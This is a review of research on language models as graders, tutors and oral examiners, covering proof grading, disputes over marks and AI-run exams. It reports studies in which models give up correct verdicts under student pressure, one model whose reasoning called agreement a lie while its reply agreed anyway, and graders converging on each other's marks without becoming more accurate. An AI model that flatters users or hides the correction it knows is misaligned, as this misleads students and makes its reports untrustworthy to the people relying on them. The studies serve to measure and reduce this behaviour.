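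o3-mini is a small model from early 2025, but newer models can be too strict in a similar way. Under the strict prompt that Sapkota and Murshed tried on a mathematics exam, models took marks off for ambiguous notation and missing explanations, and sometimes withheld credit for partly correct ideas.

A language model that relies closely on a reference solution can also mark correct work as wrong. Yeadon and colleagues had models grade answers to physics questions using deliberately false solutions. Human markers had given full marks to 57 per cent of the answers, so the models probably marked down some correct work when they deferred to a false solution.

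### Judging how serious an error is

*Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) gives an example of how a small slip can complicate grading. In an electromagnetism problem, a student used 0.16 m for a distance that the question gave as 0.15 m. Every later number that depends on the distance is then wrong, even if the physics is right. Graders might disagree about whether to take off a single mark for the slip or a mark for each wrong number.

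ProofGrader graded some AI-written proofs harshly. When one proof mislabelled a point in a geometry problem, the grader treated the later claims about angles and lines as unproved, although the approach was valid. It also penalised false starts that a model had abandoned before giving a complete and correct proof, whereas human graders marked only the final argument.

Other models have been too generous with weak work. *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade AI-written proofs from 0 to 7. The model could usually tell complete proofs from incomplete ones, but it almost never gave less than 3, even to solutions with no real progress. On proofs from the 2025 IMO and its American counterpart, USAMO, its mark was within one point of the human mark for 32 per cent of solutions, compared with 56 per cent if it had given every solution the most common mark.

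Assigning partial credit is harder than deciding whether a proof is correct because the grader must judge how far an unfinished argument has got. The approach might be one step from a proof or might never work, and a model that knows a different proof may not be able to tell which.

RefGrader is a procedure for giving the model a more useful comparison. The model groups known solutions by approach, picks the group closest to the attempt, and breaks that approach into its main steps. It then divides the seven points among the steps and grades the attempt against them. The table shows how this changed the QWK with human marks:

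| Information and procedure | IMO and USAMO 2025 | Harder IMO shortlist problems |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and attempt only | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| With a matching reference solution | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| With a matching solution and a basic rubric | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Best version of the rubric | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Running the simple grader many times and averaging its marks gave no consistent improvement, so the extra computing does not explain RefGrader's gain. RefGrader works partly by comparing a solution with one that takes the same approach, much as the error-location study used corrected attempts. This requires known solutions, which a teacher may not have for a new question, and an original method might have no close match among them.

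### Why a correlation of 0.96 is not enough

Luong and colleagues built another grader, ProofAutoGrader, which gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a reference solution and detailed guidelines for each problem. They tested it on 840 proofs that 14 AI models wrote for 30 basic and 30 advanced problems. Each model's average mark from the grader correlated with its average human mark at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. Averaging over 30 proofs cancels much of the error in individual marks.

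A rough calculation shows how much error such a correlation can hide. On the advanced problems, the models' average human marks had a standard deviation of about 1.16 points on the seven-point scale. Suppose that the grader's mark for each proof is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points. Over 30 proofs, the error in the average shrinks to 2/√30, or about 0.37 points. The expected correlation is then

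1.16 / √(1.16² + 0.37²) ≈ 0.95

A grader that is often off by 2 points on a single proof could still rank the 14 models almost perfectly. The correlation therefore doesn't rule out errors that large in ProofAutoGrader, though it isn't evidence of them either. Marking every proof too high by the same amount would also leave the correlation unchanged, and ProofAutoGrader tended to mark too high.

When Luong's team tested models on individual proofs, the results were much worse. The models sorted 1,000 proofs into four categories, from correct to incorrect, with about the same number in each. The most accurate, o3, got 54 per cent right, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing. The models also had no reference solution or guidelines. The researchers attribute the contrast with ProofAutoGrader's high correlations both to this and to the difficulty of judging proofs individually.

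ProofAutoGrader's mistakes included accepting bad logic and rejecting largely sound work. One proof showed that A was at least B and at least C, then concluded that B was at least C. The grader missed this error, although B could be smaller than C (for example, if A is 10, B is 2 and C is 5). Another proof used a method that the guidelines had not anticipated, and its key lemma left out a condition that was easy to supply. A human grader gave the proof 6 out of 7, but ProofAutoGrader marked the whole solution wrong.

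### Results with newer models

Current models are much better at mathematics than the models in most of these tests, so their grading may be better too. Evidence from 2026 is mixed. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) produced 48 solutions by planting errors in correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems. Two human experts agreed with each other at a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76. With a reference solution and marking scheme, the models stayed below 0.70 under ordinary prompting. Without either, the best model reached 0.53.

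Gemini 3 Pro's most common mark over 16 runs with the full information had a QWK of 0.45 and was 1.4 points too high on average. Ospanov and colleagues then had the model argue for each possible mark from 0 to 7 and repeatedly judge how fair the arguments were. Its QWK rose to 0.63, and its marks were 0.3 points too high on average. The model had not changed, so some of the original error came from how it chose marks rather than from a lack of mathematical knowledge.

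The test has two important limits. The four models with the most detailed results, including Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, are weaker than the latest models from the leading companies. And because the researchers started from reference solutions, the test provides little evidence about whether a grader would accept a different valid method.

The latest models have done better at judging software. In *sudo L7* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra judged whether attempts at programming tasks met each item of a rubric. On five tasks, they agreed with a software engineer on 85 to 86 per cent of items, about as often as a second engineer did (85 per cent). The models differed more when choosing the better of two attempts. Gemini agreed with the first engineer on 14 of 15 pairs, Claude on 13 and GPT-6 Astra on 9.

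These figures may be somewhat too high. When all the models agreed, the engineers saw the shared verdict before giving their own, which could have swayed them towards it. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 also did well on code in the computer vision exam that Habibullah and colleagues used.

### What computer-checked proof can settle

A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions. This removes the risk that a fluent but false argument will persuade the grader.

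Students usually write proofs in ordinary language, so a person or a model has to translate them into Lean before it can check them. Lean may then accept an incomplete proof because the translator filled in a missing step, or reject a sound one because the translator made a mistake. A grader therefore has to check that the translation states the same problem and follows the student's argument.

When a proof is missing a step, the translator can put a placeholder there and have Lean check the rest. This can show which steps hold and exactly what remains to be proved, which is useful for awarding partial credit. But Lean's check does not establish how many marks the missing step is worth, or whether the course allowed the student to leave it out. Luong and colleagues note that deciding whether a claim has enough justification is partly subjective, even for expert Olympiad graders.

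In the opening example, Lean would not accept the division by x without a proof that x is not zero. The rubric would still determine whether the student should get one mark or two for finding x = 5.

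## Can a machine grader be argued into a wrong correction?

Some machine graders let students dispute a correction. Suppose a student solves x² = 5x by dividing both sides by x and finds only x = 5. The grader correctly replies that the solution x = 0 is missing. The student objects that the class notes allow cancelling a common factor, and that 5 works in the original equation. The grader agrees that both sides equal 25, apologises and restores the mark. But the check shows only that 5 is a solution, and cancelling x is invalid when x = 0, whatever the notes say. The objection gave the grader no good reason to change its correct verdict.

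Not every concession is an error. It depends on whether the first verdict was right:

| First verdict | Grader holds | Grader yields |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The right verdict stands | The grader replaces a right verdict with a wrong one |
| Wrong | The error stands | The grader repairs its error |

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to move towards what the user says or wants, regardless of the evidence. Researchers often measure it with a flip rate, the share of answers that a model changes after an objection. This rate counts changes from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong. A grader with a flip rate of zero would still be flawed, because it would never withdraw the false corrections it makes unprompted. A grader that gives in to every "you're wrong" without rechecking its answer will fix its errors only by luck.

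### The same argument as a rebuttal and side by side

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested whether a model judges an argument differently when it comes from a user in conversation. They used multiple-choice questions ranging from everyday common sense to medicine, and paired each model's answer and reasoning with another model's different answer. The first answer was right in about half of the pairs, and the other model's answer was right in the rest.

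The model then received the rival argument either as a user's reply to its own answer or together with the question and that answer, in which case it had to pick the more accurate of the two answers.

Overall, eight models from 2024 and 2025 gave up a right answer 45 per cent of the time after a rebuttal and 31 per cent of the time in the side-by-side comparison. The figures were 24 and 13 per cent for GPT-4.1, and 80 and 43 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o mini was the exception and gave up right answers more often in the side-by-side comparison (36 per cent) than after a rebuttal (27 per cent). The rival argument was the same both times, so the difference comes from how it was presented to the model. This is one reason to separate the questioner from the evaluator in an oral exam.

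### Detailed reasoning and casual phrasing

Kim and Khashabi also varied how much reasoning the objection contained and how the user phrased it. The table gives averages over the eight models. The last column, calculated from the two before it, shows how often the first verdict can be right before yielding does more harm than good.

| Form of the objection | Gives up a right answer | Gives up a wrong answer | Yielding helps only if fewer first verdicts are right than |
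|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers side by side | 31% | 56% | 64% |
| Formal, with full reasoning | 45% | 66% | 59% |
| Formal, with half the reasoning cut | 34% | 52% | 60% |
| Formal, answer only | 16% | 32% | 66% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 43% | 65% | 60% |
| Casual remark on where the arguments differ | 38% | 59% | 61% |
| "The answer should be C." | 76% | 93% | 55% |

When the first answer was right, the objection was always wrong, so the first column shows the effect of bad arguments. Adding full reasoning to a wrong answer made it almost three times as persuasive. The quality of the reasoning also mattered. Another model rated 319 pairs of arguments, and on average it rated successful rebuttals slightly higher than the original arguments and failed rebuttals clearly lower.

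The most persuasive objection was a flat assertion with no reasoning. Kim and Khashabi attribute this to its casual, assertive style. But only their formal objections included an instruction to weigh the new information against the model's earlier analysis, which may explain part of the gap. Assertiveness probably matters too, since the more tentative "Are you sure?" was equally casual but much less persuasive.

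Suppose students dispute 100 verdicts, of which 80 are right. At the rates in the table, if every student said "The answer should be C", the grader would change about 61 right verdicts to wrong ones and correct about 19 wrong ones, leaving 38 right. If the grader instead compared the answers side by side, 66 would be right, still fewer than the 80 it would keep by ignoring every objection. Graders in real use may change their verdicts less often, because the experiment used only questions on which models had disagreed, and these are harder than most. The errors would also tend to raise marks, since few students dispute a mark they think is too high.

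### Judging a statement or a speaker

A model's verdict can change without an objection if the prompt attributes the answer to a person. Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür (2025), in *From Fact to Judgment*, gave five small models true and false answers to 790 questions that test common misconceptions. In one version, the model judged whether a statement was correct. In the other, one speaker asked the question, a second gave the same answer, and the model judged whether the second speaker was correct. The table shows how often each model said yes.

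| Model | True answer: statement | True answer: speaker | False answer: statement | False answer: speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60% | 75% | 20% | 33% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 57% | 75% | 10% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74% | 84% | 24% | 36% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35% | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 26% | 17% | 15% |

The first three models accepted answers attributed to a speaker more often, whether the answers were true or false. GPT-4o mini accepted many more false answers but also more true ones, so its overall accuracy only went from 70 to 71 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B accepted a speaker's answers less often, and Rabbani and colleagues call it overly critical. The evidence for that is weaker because the shift was small, the model already rejected most true statements, and the researchers report statistically significant changes only for the first three models.

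The researchers then told each model, without offering evidence, that its correct verdict was wrong and asked it to re-evaluate. All five models became much less accurate, and Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on true statements fell to 0.1 per cent. In the follow-up paper *DialDefer*, Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues again found that models judged the same claim differently when it came from a speaker. They named the effect dialogic deference.

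### Hints from students and pressure on tutors

Students can also sway a model before it gives a verdict. Arvin (2025), in *Check My Work?*, put 14,042 multiple-choice questions to five OpenAI models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families. The student either mentioned no answer, asked about one option ("Is it...?"), or named two options as possibilities. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model, rose by as much as 14.7 percentage points when the student mentioned the right answer and fell by as much as 15 points when the student mentioned only wrong answers.

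Larger models switched answers less often. GPT-4.1 switched to an option the student had mentioned in 6 per cent of cases, compared with 19 per cent for GPT-4.1 nano. These figures include switches to the right answer. The models also had to reply with a single letter and couldn't reason in the reply, which may have made them easier to sway. Arvin points out that this is unfair, because students who already know the answer get better help than students with a misconception, who need it more. Text inside a submitted answer can also sway a grader, even if the student never gets to reply.

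Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested newer models as tutors. In each conversation, a simulated student stated a misconception, the tutor replied, and the student pressed the tutor to agree. The researchers scored the tutor's second reply, counting it as sycophantic if it endorsed the misconception or substantially blurred the correction. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both failed in about 14 per cent of 4,529 conversations, but under different kinds of pressure:

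| Pressure from the student | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced ideas that don't apply, such as relativity in a basic mechanics question | 8% | 18% |
| Authority, such as "my notes say I'm right" | 17% | 15% |
| Feelings, such as "please don't tell me I'm wrong" | 18% | 9% |

How confident the student sounded made little difference, except with misplaced advanced ideas. Claude gave way to these in 27 per cent of conversations when the student sounded unsure, and in 12 to 14 per cent when the student sounded more confident.

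Deciding whether a tutor had given way was difficult. The same two models served as judges, and GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own replies, while Claude flagged 14 per cent of them. Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed all 530 replies on which the judges disagreed and counted 520 as sycophantic. They also checked 98 replies on which the judges agreed and found 10 failures that both had missed. If the judges missed failures at that rate throughout, the true figure would be about 23 per cent rather than 14.

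That estimate is rough, and it depends on the benchmark's designers making the final decisions. The test also had no comparison in which the student continued without applying pressure, so some of the failures might be mistakes the tutor would have made anyway.

### Pressure over many turns

A persistent student can object more than once. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had a language model play a user who holds a false belief, never concedes, and answers each reply with a new argument. The conversation ended when the model under test asserted the false belief as a general truth, or after 25 turns. The table shows the share of 100 conversations that had ended in such a collapse by each point:

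| Model | 5 turns | 10 turns | 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% |

In 2 to 8 per cent of conversations, the model never gave the correct position. In the rest of the collapses, it gave the correct position before giving in. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, then gave in on the twelfth turn. In its reasoning trace, the working it wrote before replying, DeepSeek called agreement a lie and planned a corrective note, but it left the note out of the reply. The correct fact was still in the trace in 83 per cent of DeepSeek's collapses and in half of the Claude collapses that had a trace.

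The 25-turn figures may be too high because Claude Sonnet 5 judged every reply and one mistaken verdict was enough to end a conversation. If the judge wrongly reported a collapse in just 1 per cent of turns, 22 per cent of conversations would be counted as collapsing within 25 turns even if the tested model never gave way. A human checked 50 replies from these conversations, half of them judged to be collapses, and agreed with the judge on 86 per cent. The five-turn figures are less affected, and they are more realistic because few students would object 24 times.

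Tang and colleagues found that the model's position weakened after 44 per cent of emotional appeals but only 20 per cent of fallacious logical arguments. But the simulated user chose its own tactics, and may have turned to emotional appeals when the model's position was already weakening. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text, and found that appeals to authority worked better than social pressure on the first attempt, but social pressure worked better with repetition.

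Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, used shorter and more natural conversations, with five messages from the user. Eight current models were sycophantic in 26 to 64 per cent of 390 scenarios, with GPT-6 Astra at 27 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 64. These figures also cover faults such as unearned praise. On average, the models gave way to pressure without new evidence in 33 per cent of scenarios. The rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers built two versions of each scenario and preferred one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, had already failed.

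When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed the models to put accuracy first, the sycophancy rate fell from 27 to 3 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and from 64 to 7 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. However, both models more often ignored or misrepresented what users said about their feelings.

### How many reversals are real?

A high rate of sycophancy can include many good corrections. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro questions in algebra and medicine, then argued against each answer. The rebuttal supported a wrong answer if the model had been right, and the right answer if it had been wrong. The study reports sycophancy in 58.2 per cent of cases, but in three-quarters of those the model moved from a wrong answer to a right one. It moved from right to wrong in only 14.7 per cent of all cases.

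The 14.7 per cent is a share of all cases, including those in which the first answer was wrong, so it is not the chance that an objection will overturn a right answer. It also depends on GPT-4o's decisions about whether each answer matched the reference, and humans checked only 20 of those decisions in each subject. About three-quarters of the changes from right to wrong were on medical questions, where two good answers can differ a lot in wording.

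Pulipaka and colleagues repeated the procedure in September 2026 with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on 400 of the questions. They used the strongest form of rebuttal, which included a made-up citation. With GPT-4o as the scorer, 93 answers seemed to change between right and wrong. When Gemini 3.8 Flash scored the same answers, only 40 did, and the two scorers agreed on 29 of the changes.

The researchers' judging model, which read whole exchanges, found no wrong correction in 20 of the 40 cases Gemini had flagged. The researchers checked those 20 by hand and found that nine were valid corrections. In the other 11, Luna had kept its correct position, but Gemini had marked the new wording wrong.

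Pulipaka and colleagues say that Luna gave up a correct answer in the remaining 20 cases, but their counts don't support this. Gemini had labelled only 19 of the 40 changes as right to wrong, and 11 of those were the scoring errors. That leaves at most 8 real losses by Gemini's labels, or 2 per cent of the 400 exchanges. The researchers' description would give 5 per cent. The original scorer's total of 93 would have given a sycophancy rate of 23 per cent.

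The rerun shows that a weak scorer can create many apparent reversals. Because it used a different model's answers, it does not show how many of the reversals in the original SycEval data were false. Kim and Khashabi's main results and Arvin's don't have this problem, because both used multiple-choice questions, which can be scored without a model.

Models also sometimes change their answers when nobody objects, so an ordinary flip rate can overstate the effect of an objection. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, therefore asked each question again with and without the objection, kept everything else identical, and counted only the difference in how often the answer changed. In one set of arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about 26 per cent of its answers without any objection.

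Most of the experiment used moral questions, and the researchers did not score those verdicts as right or wrong, so it measured how easily models changed their verdicts rather than how often they made mistakes. The share of verdicts that GPT-5 mini changed rose by 38 percentage points when the user stated the opposite opinion, but by only 5 points when the user mildly questioned the verdict. For Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. Across ten models, the two effects were almost unrelated. Neither a stated opinion nor mild questioning moved Claude Opus 5.

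Models also shifted their answers much more on questions they had answered inconsistently across attempts. If the same holds for grading, grades on borderline work will be the easiest to change by arguing. On arithmetic, where there is a right answer, Huang and Zhang found that one model reworked the problem after an objection and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without showing any work.

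There is strong evidence that models can give up right answers when challenged, but no single rate describes this sycophancy. Most of the figures for current models come from tutoring or general conversation rather than marking, so a school would need to test its own grader with valid and invalid objections to both right and wrong verdicts.

### When students accept a wrong correction

A mistaken grader can also put pressure on a student who was right, but there is little evidence on this. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) compared computer science students' reactions to tutors they saw as human or AI. Four of the comments about mistakes concerned a tutor that had marked a correct answer wrong. Students thought less of a tutor after noticing a mistake but usually explained it away or played it down, especially if the tutor admitted and corrected it. Their reactions did not differ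 consistently between human and AI tutors.

Studies that rely on students' reports can count only the errors that students notice. In *WIP* (2025), which describes a GPT-4o tutor for circuit analysis, one of 66 responses reported errors in the feedback. The tutor told another student that an answer was wrong, then showed the same answer as correct. That student could see the contradiction on the screen, but a student whose valid method differs from the tutor's has no such clue and may take the criticism to mean that they don't understand the subject.

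*AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) suggests that students readily spot false references but tend to miss flawed reasoning, which takes knowledge of the subject to detect. Challenging the model may not help, because it may repeat the error or simply apologise and agree, and the student cannot tell whether the new answer is better. If a grader accepts every objection, its agreement is not evidence that the student was right.

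A wrong verdict can also lead a student to stop working. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes an experiment with GPT-3.5, now an old model, in which the chatbot failed several times to fix faulty code and then told the student that the code had no errors. The student closed the session. The researchers could not tell whether other students also left believing that the task was faulty or that they were unable to solve it.

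None of these four studies measured how often students accept a false correction. An experiment could tell randomly chosen students that their correct answers were wrong, record how many changed their answers, and explain the deception afterwards. It would also need to compare students of different ability, since those who know less are probably less able to resist a false correction.

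## Can an AI conduct and grade an oral exam?

Students in a product-management course at New York University (NYU) were handing in thoughtful, well-written project reports, but when their teachers questioned them in class, many could not explain a single decision in their own work. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026) argue that, because of language models, good writing is no longer evidence that its author has thought about the subject. A supervised written exam restores some of that evidence, but an oral examiner can more easily question each student about their own project and follow up on vague answers.

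Oral exams became rare mainly because they took so much staff time. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) cites a computing course in which 21 staff spent about 180 hours giving 628 students two five-minute exams each. *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* (2025) proposed having a language model question students about work they upload. Employers had already tried AI voice interviews with about 70,000 job applicants.

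A good examiner may ask students different questions, but the questions should be comparably difficult. If an answer is vague, the examiner has to probe without giving the answer away, and should give credit only for what the student supplied. Suppose a student says she would test a new feature by "trying it on some users". The examiner asks, "So you'd choose them at random and compare them with a control group?" and she says yes. The transcript now describes a sound experiment, but the random selection and the control group were the examiner's ideas, so the student shouldn't get credit for them.

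### A spoken exam at NYU

Ipeirotis and Rizakos used a voice AI for the course's final exam, with 36 students in autumn 2025 and 37 in spring 2026. Students took it at home at any time within nine days and recorded themselves on a webcam. The exams lasted 22 minutes on average in the autumn and 30 in the spring.

Three agents (language models with separate instructions) each ran one part of the exam. The first checked the student's identity, the second asked about their project, and the third discussed a case from the course. The split was meant to stop a problem in one part from spreading to the next. The project agent worked from a short description and couldn't open the student's report or slides.

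The agents often failed to follow their instructions. The prompt prohibited asking more than one question per turn, but in the autumn 31 per cent of the questioning turns contained at least two. For the spring exam, the researchers added a program that detected these turns and made the model try again, and the share fell to 11 per cent. When students asked the agent to repeat a question, it often changed the meaning by rewording the question. Stricter instructions made this less common but did not stop it.

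The agent also interrupted students who were thinking. The voice platform treated five seconds of silence as a possible dropped call, so the agent asked, "Are you there?" The prompt specified a ten-second wait, but the platform's setting overrode it. Students still complained of interruptions after the researchers raised the limit to 15 seconds. The researchers now plan to raise it to 30.

In the autumn, the agent had to pick one of eight cases at random from a list in its prompt. It picked a case about the property company Zillow in six of the first seven exams. In a fair draw, any one case would come up that often only about once in 5,000 tries. After the researchers removed Zillow from the list, the agent picked a case on predictive policing in 14 of the next 22 exams. Early students could have told later ones what to prepare. In the spring, ordinary software drew the case, and the most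 common one came up in 8 of 37 exams. But a fair draw doesn't make the cases equally hard. More students also complained in the spring than in the autumn that adaptive questioning was unfair.

The researchers told the graders to allow for the examiner's faults. For example, when the examiner asked several questions at once, the graders were to mark only the ones the student had answered. This protects students from losing marks for the questions they missed, but it can't show what they would have said if the examiner had asked one clear question at a time.

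Grading cost about $0.29 per exam in the autumn and $0.96 in the spring, when a more expensive model wrote the final report. A $99 monthly subscription covered the voice calls. Without it, a 30-minute exam would cost about $3.40 in total. Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimate that two human graders would have cost about $750 for the autumn class, or $21 per student.

### Voice, accent and stress

In the autumn, the agent used a clone of a professor's voice, made from a recording of a conference speech. Students called it "aggressive" and "condescending", and one wrote, "Make it less mean." The complaints stopped when the researchers switched to a calm preset voice.

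Of the students who answered a survey, 83 per cent found the autumn exam more stressful than a written one, compared with 63 per cent for the spring exam. The share who found the questions clear rose from 33 to 78 per cent. The researchers had changed several things between the two exams, so they can't tell which change helped. Some students with anxiety-related accommodations said the AI exam was less stressful than their usual exams.

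About two-thirds of respondents in each class agreed that the exam tested their actual understanding. But only 20 per cent in the autumn and 22 per cent in the spring said that it measured their understanding better than a written exam. Half of the autumn respondents and 41 per cent of the spring ones said that it did worse.

Speech recognition can also distort the evidence, because the graders read only a transcript, where a misheard word looks like the student's own. Ipeirotis and Rizakos suggest that a language model can often work out the intended word from context, but did not measure how often it did. *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (2025), which used medical speech from Nigeria, the UK and the US, found that language models' ability to repair such errors varied with accent and context.

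An AI could grade speakers with some accents less reliably than others. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) describes a system that scores learners' spoken English. The correlation between its scores and the reference scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.94 across first-language groups, but each group had only 4 to 20 speakers, so much of that range could be chance. The system's word timings were also less reliable for the least proficient speakers with the strongest accents.

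In the spring, NYU students could see a live transcript and correct mistakes as they spoke. A transcript doesn't help with another difficulty one international student described, "articulating my thoughts under pressure in English". A spoken exam favours people who can put an answer together quickly, whether or not the course teaches speed.

### Three graders that read each other's marks

A Claude, a GPT and a Gemini model scored each NYU transcript from 0 to 4 on five qualities, for a total out of 20. Each model first scored alone, then read the other two models' scores, reasons and quotations from the transcript, and could revise its own scores. Claude, acting as chair, combined the results into a final grade.

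| | Autumn, before | Autumn, after | Spring, before | Spring, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three scores identical | 29% | 74% | 49% | 86% |
| Scores at least 2 points apart | 11% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Gemini's average total minus Claude's | 3.25 | 1.08 | 1.97 | 0.38 |

The models may have corrected one another's mistakes or merely converged on similar scores. Ipeirotis and Rizakos favour the first explanation, partly because the models gave specific reasons for changing their scores. One grader lowered two scores after reading the others' evidence but kept a top score for risk, quoting the student's plan to refer difficult contracts to lawyers.

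The researchers also point out that Gemini, the most lenient grader, changed its grades the most, but this would happen if the models simply moved toward their average. In the autumn, the first-round averages were 16.3 for Gemini, 13.7 for GPT and 13.0 for Claude, with an overall mean of 14.3. If each model had moved two-thirds of the way to that mean, Gemini would have dropped 1.3 points, GPT would have risen 0.4 and Claude 0.9. The actual changes were −1.3, +0.3 and +0.9, and the overall mean stayed at 14.3. Individual students' grades may have changed for good reasons, but the averages aren't evidence that they did.

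A better test would have included a control in which each model marked the transcript again without seeing the other marks. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, ran such a control with seven models that judged whether computer programs were correct. After the models read each other's verdicts and reasons once, the share of unanimous decisions rose from 39.5 to 95.2 per cent, but accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Asking the models to look again without showing them any other verdicts produced 80 per cent of that rise. Showing them random verdicts with stock justifications produced 69 per cent of it.

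Discussion can help when one of the models is right. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave multiple-choice questions to five copies of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. On the questions that divided them, the copies changed 37 per cent of their answers when only asked to reconsider. Individual accuracy was 45.9 per cent when they read the others' reasoning and 42.2 per cent when they only reconsidered. When at least one other copy had the right answer, switches to it outnumbered switches away from it. But across all the questions, the majority vote was right 77.35 per cent of the time under both conditions.

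Discussion can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer when it is outvoted. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that, in panels of three similar judges, a judge that was right but outvoted did this 26 per cent of the time. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found that debate slightly improved accuracy but made models more likely to be unanimously wrong than reflection alone did.

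Most of these experiments used questions with definite answers, and several used weaker models than NYU's, so they don't establish what happened there. But they show that agreement can rise steeply with little gain in accuracy. That matters because NYU's safeguard sends an exam to a person if the models still disagree after deliberation, a rule that flagged one of the 37 spring exams. In Shu's experiment, at least one judge dissented on two-thirds of the panel's wrong decisions before the discussion, and none did by the third round. First-round disagreements, adjusted for Gemini's usual leniency, might therefore better identify the exams that need checking.

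The only human comparison at NYU was informal. The instructor and a teaching assistant independently graded all 36 autumn exams, and the instructor's grades were closest to those of Gemini, the lenient model. After reading the stricter models' evidence, the instructor accepted most of their lower scores, so the human grades were no longer an independent check. If the instructor's original grades were right, the final grades were too low, but the instructor may have been too generous, knowing that the course had covered some topics poorly. Ipeirotis and Rizakos report no agreement figures for the original human grades and no human comparison for the spring.

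### Who supplied the idea?

*Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) describes an exam by typed chat, used at the University of Illinois in an AI literacy course with 11 students. The student talked to an interviewer that had neither the rubric nor the reference answers, to keep it from giving answers away. A hidden evaluator, which had both, updated the student's marks after each reply and sent the interviewer brief guidance, such as to ask for more detail. The interviewer and evaluator both ran on GPT-5.2.

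Under the rubric, a student's score depended on how much help they needed. One question was how the Turing test works (an interrogator exchanges text with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which). A student who described this without prompting fully met the criterion. One who named the participants only when the interviewer asked who took part met it partially, and one who only repeated what the interviewer had said got no credit.

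Challen and Zilles first tested the system on 11 simulated students, including some that tried to get answers from the system or made things up. They invented a scientific method, the "Korvath Procedure", that no model could have learned about, because a language model playing an ignorant student might reveal real knowledge of the Turing test. The system gave every simulated student the intended grade.

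It did worse with real students. After the course, Claude Fable 5 regraded 40 attempts from the finished transcripts and matched the original grade on only 35 per cent. The live evaluator had given the top grade to 20 attempts, and Claude gave it to 2. When GPT-5.2 itself regraded the finished transcripts, it matched Claude 65 per cent of the time and the live grades about a third of the time. The disagreement was therefore mainly between grading during the conversation and grading afterwards. The live evaluator had often given full credit for points that the interviewer's detailed questions had drawn out.

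To reproduce the fault, the researchers added a simulated student who knew everything but gave only one fact per question. The rules allowed it the second-highest grade at most, but the live evaluator gave it the highest. Hiding the rubric from the interviewer had not stopped the leak, because the evaluator had put terms from the reference answer into its guidance to the interviewer, which passed them on to the student. Challen and Zilles now plan to use the live marks only to steer the conversation and to base the grade on a second reading of the whole transcript.

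They also graded ten of the transcripts without seeing the machine grades. Their grades matched the machine's on six transcripts and differed by two grades on one. They had deliberately included many disputed cases, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary ones. Their audit shows that live and later grading differ, but not which is more accurate. The students also received no course credit for the attempts, which may have affected how hard they tried.

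An AI examiner can leak answers even when it has rules about hints. *Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models* (Ting and O'Briain, 2025) describes a typed make-up exam that an AI gave to one student at Ohio State University. The AI had to get the student's consent before giving a hint. In a paraphrased extract, the student gave a loose account of Bayesian inference, a method of updating beliefs with data, and the AI then asked how the prior, likelihood and posterior would apply. The student had used none of these terms, so a grader should not give credit for naming them later. The instructor and an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, graded the transcript similarly, but one student is too few to show how well they would usually agree.

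### Questions about the student's own code

The largest deployment was in an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel in spring 2026. Sarne and colleagues report 546 sittings by 247 students over three programming exercises, and the results counted towards the course grade. Students could use AI to write their programs but then had to explain them in a typed exam, on a locked-down computer in a room with cameras and no invigilator. Typing avoided speech-recognition errors. Model costs averaged at most $1.37 per sitting.

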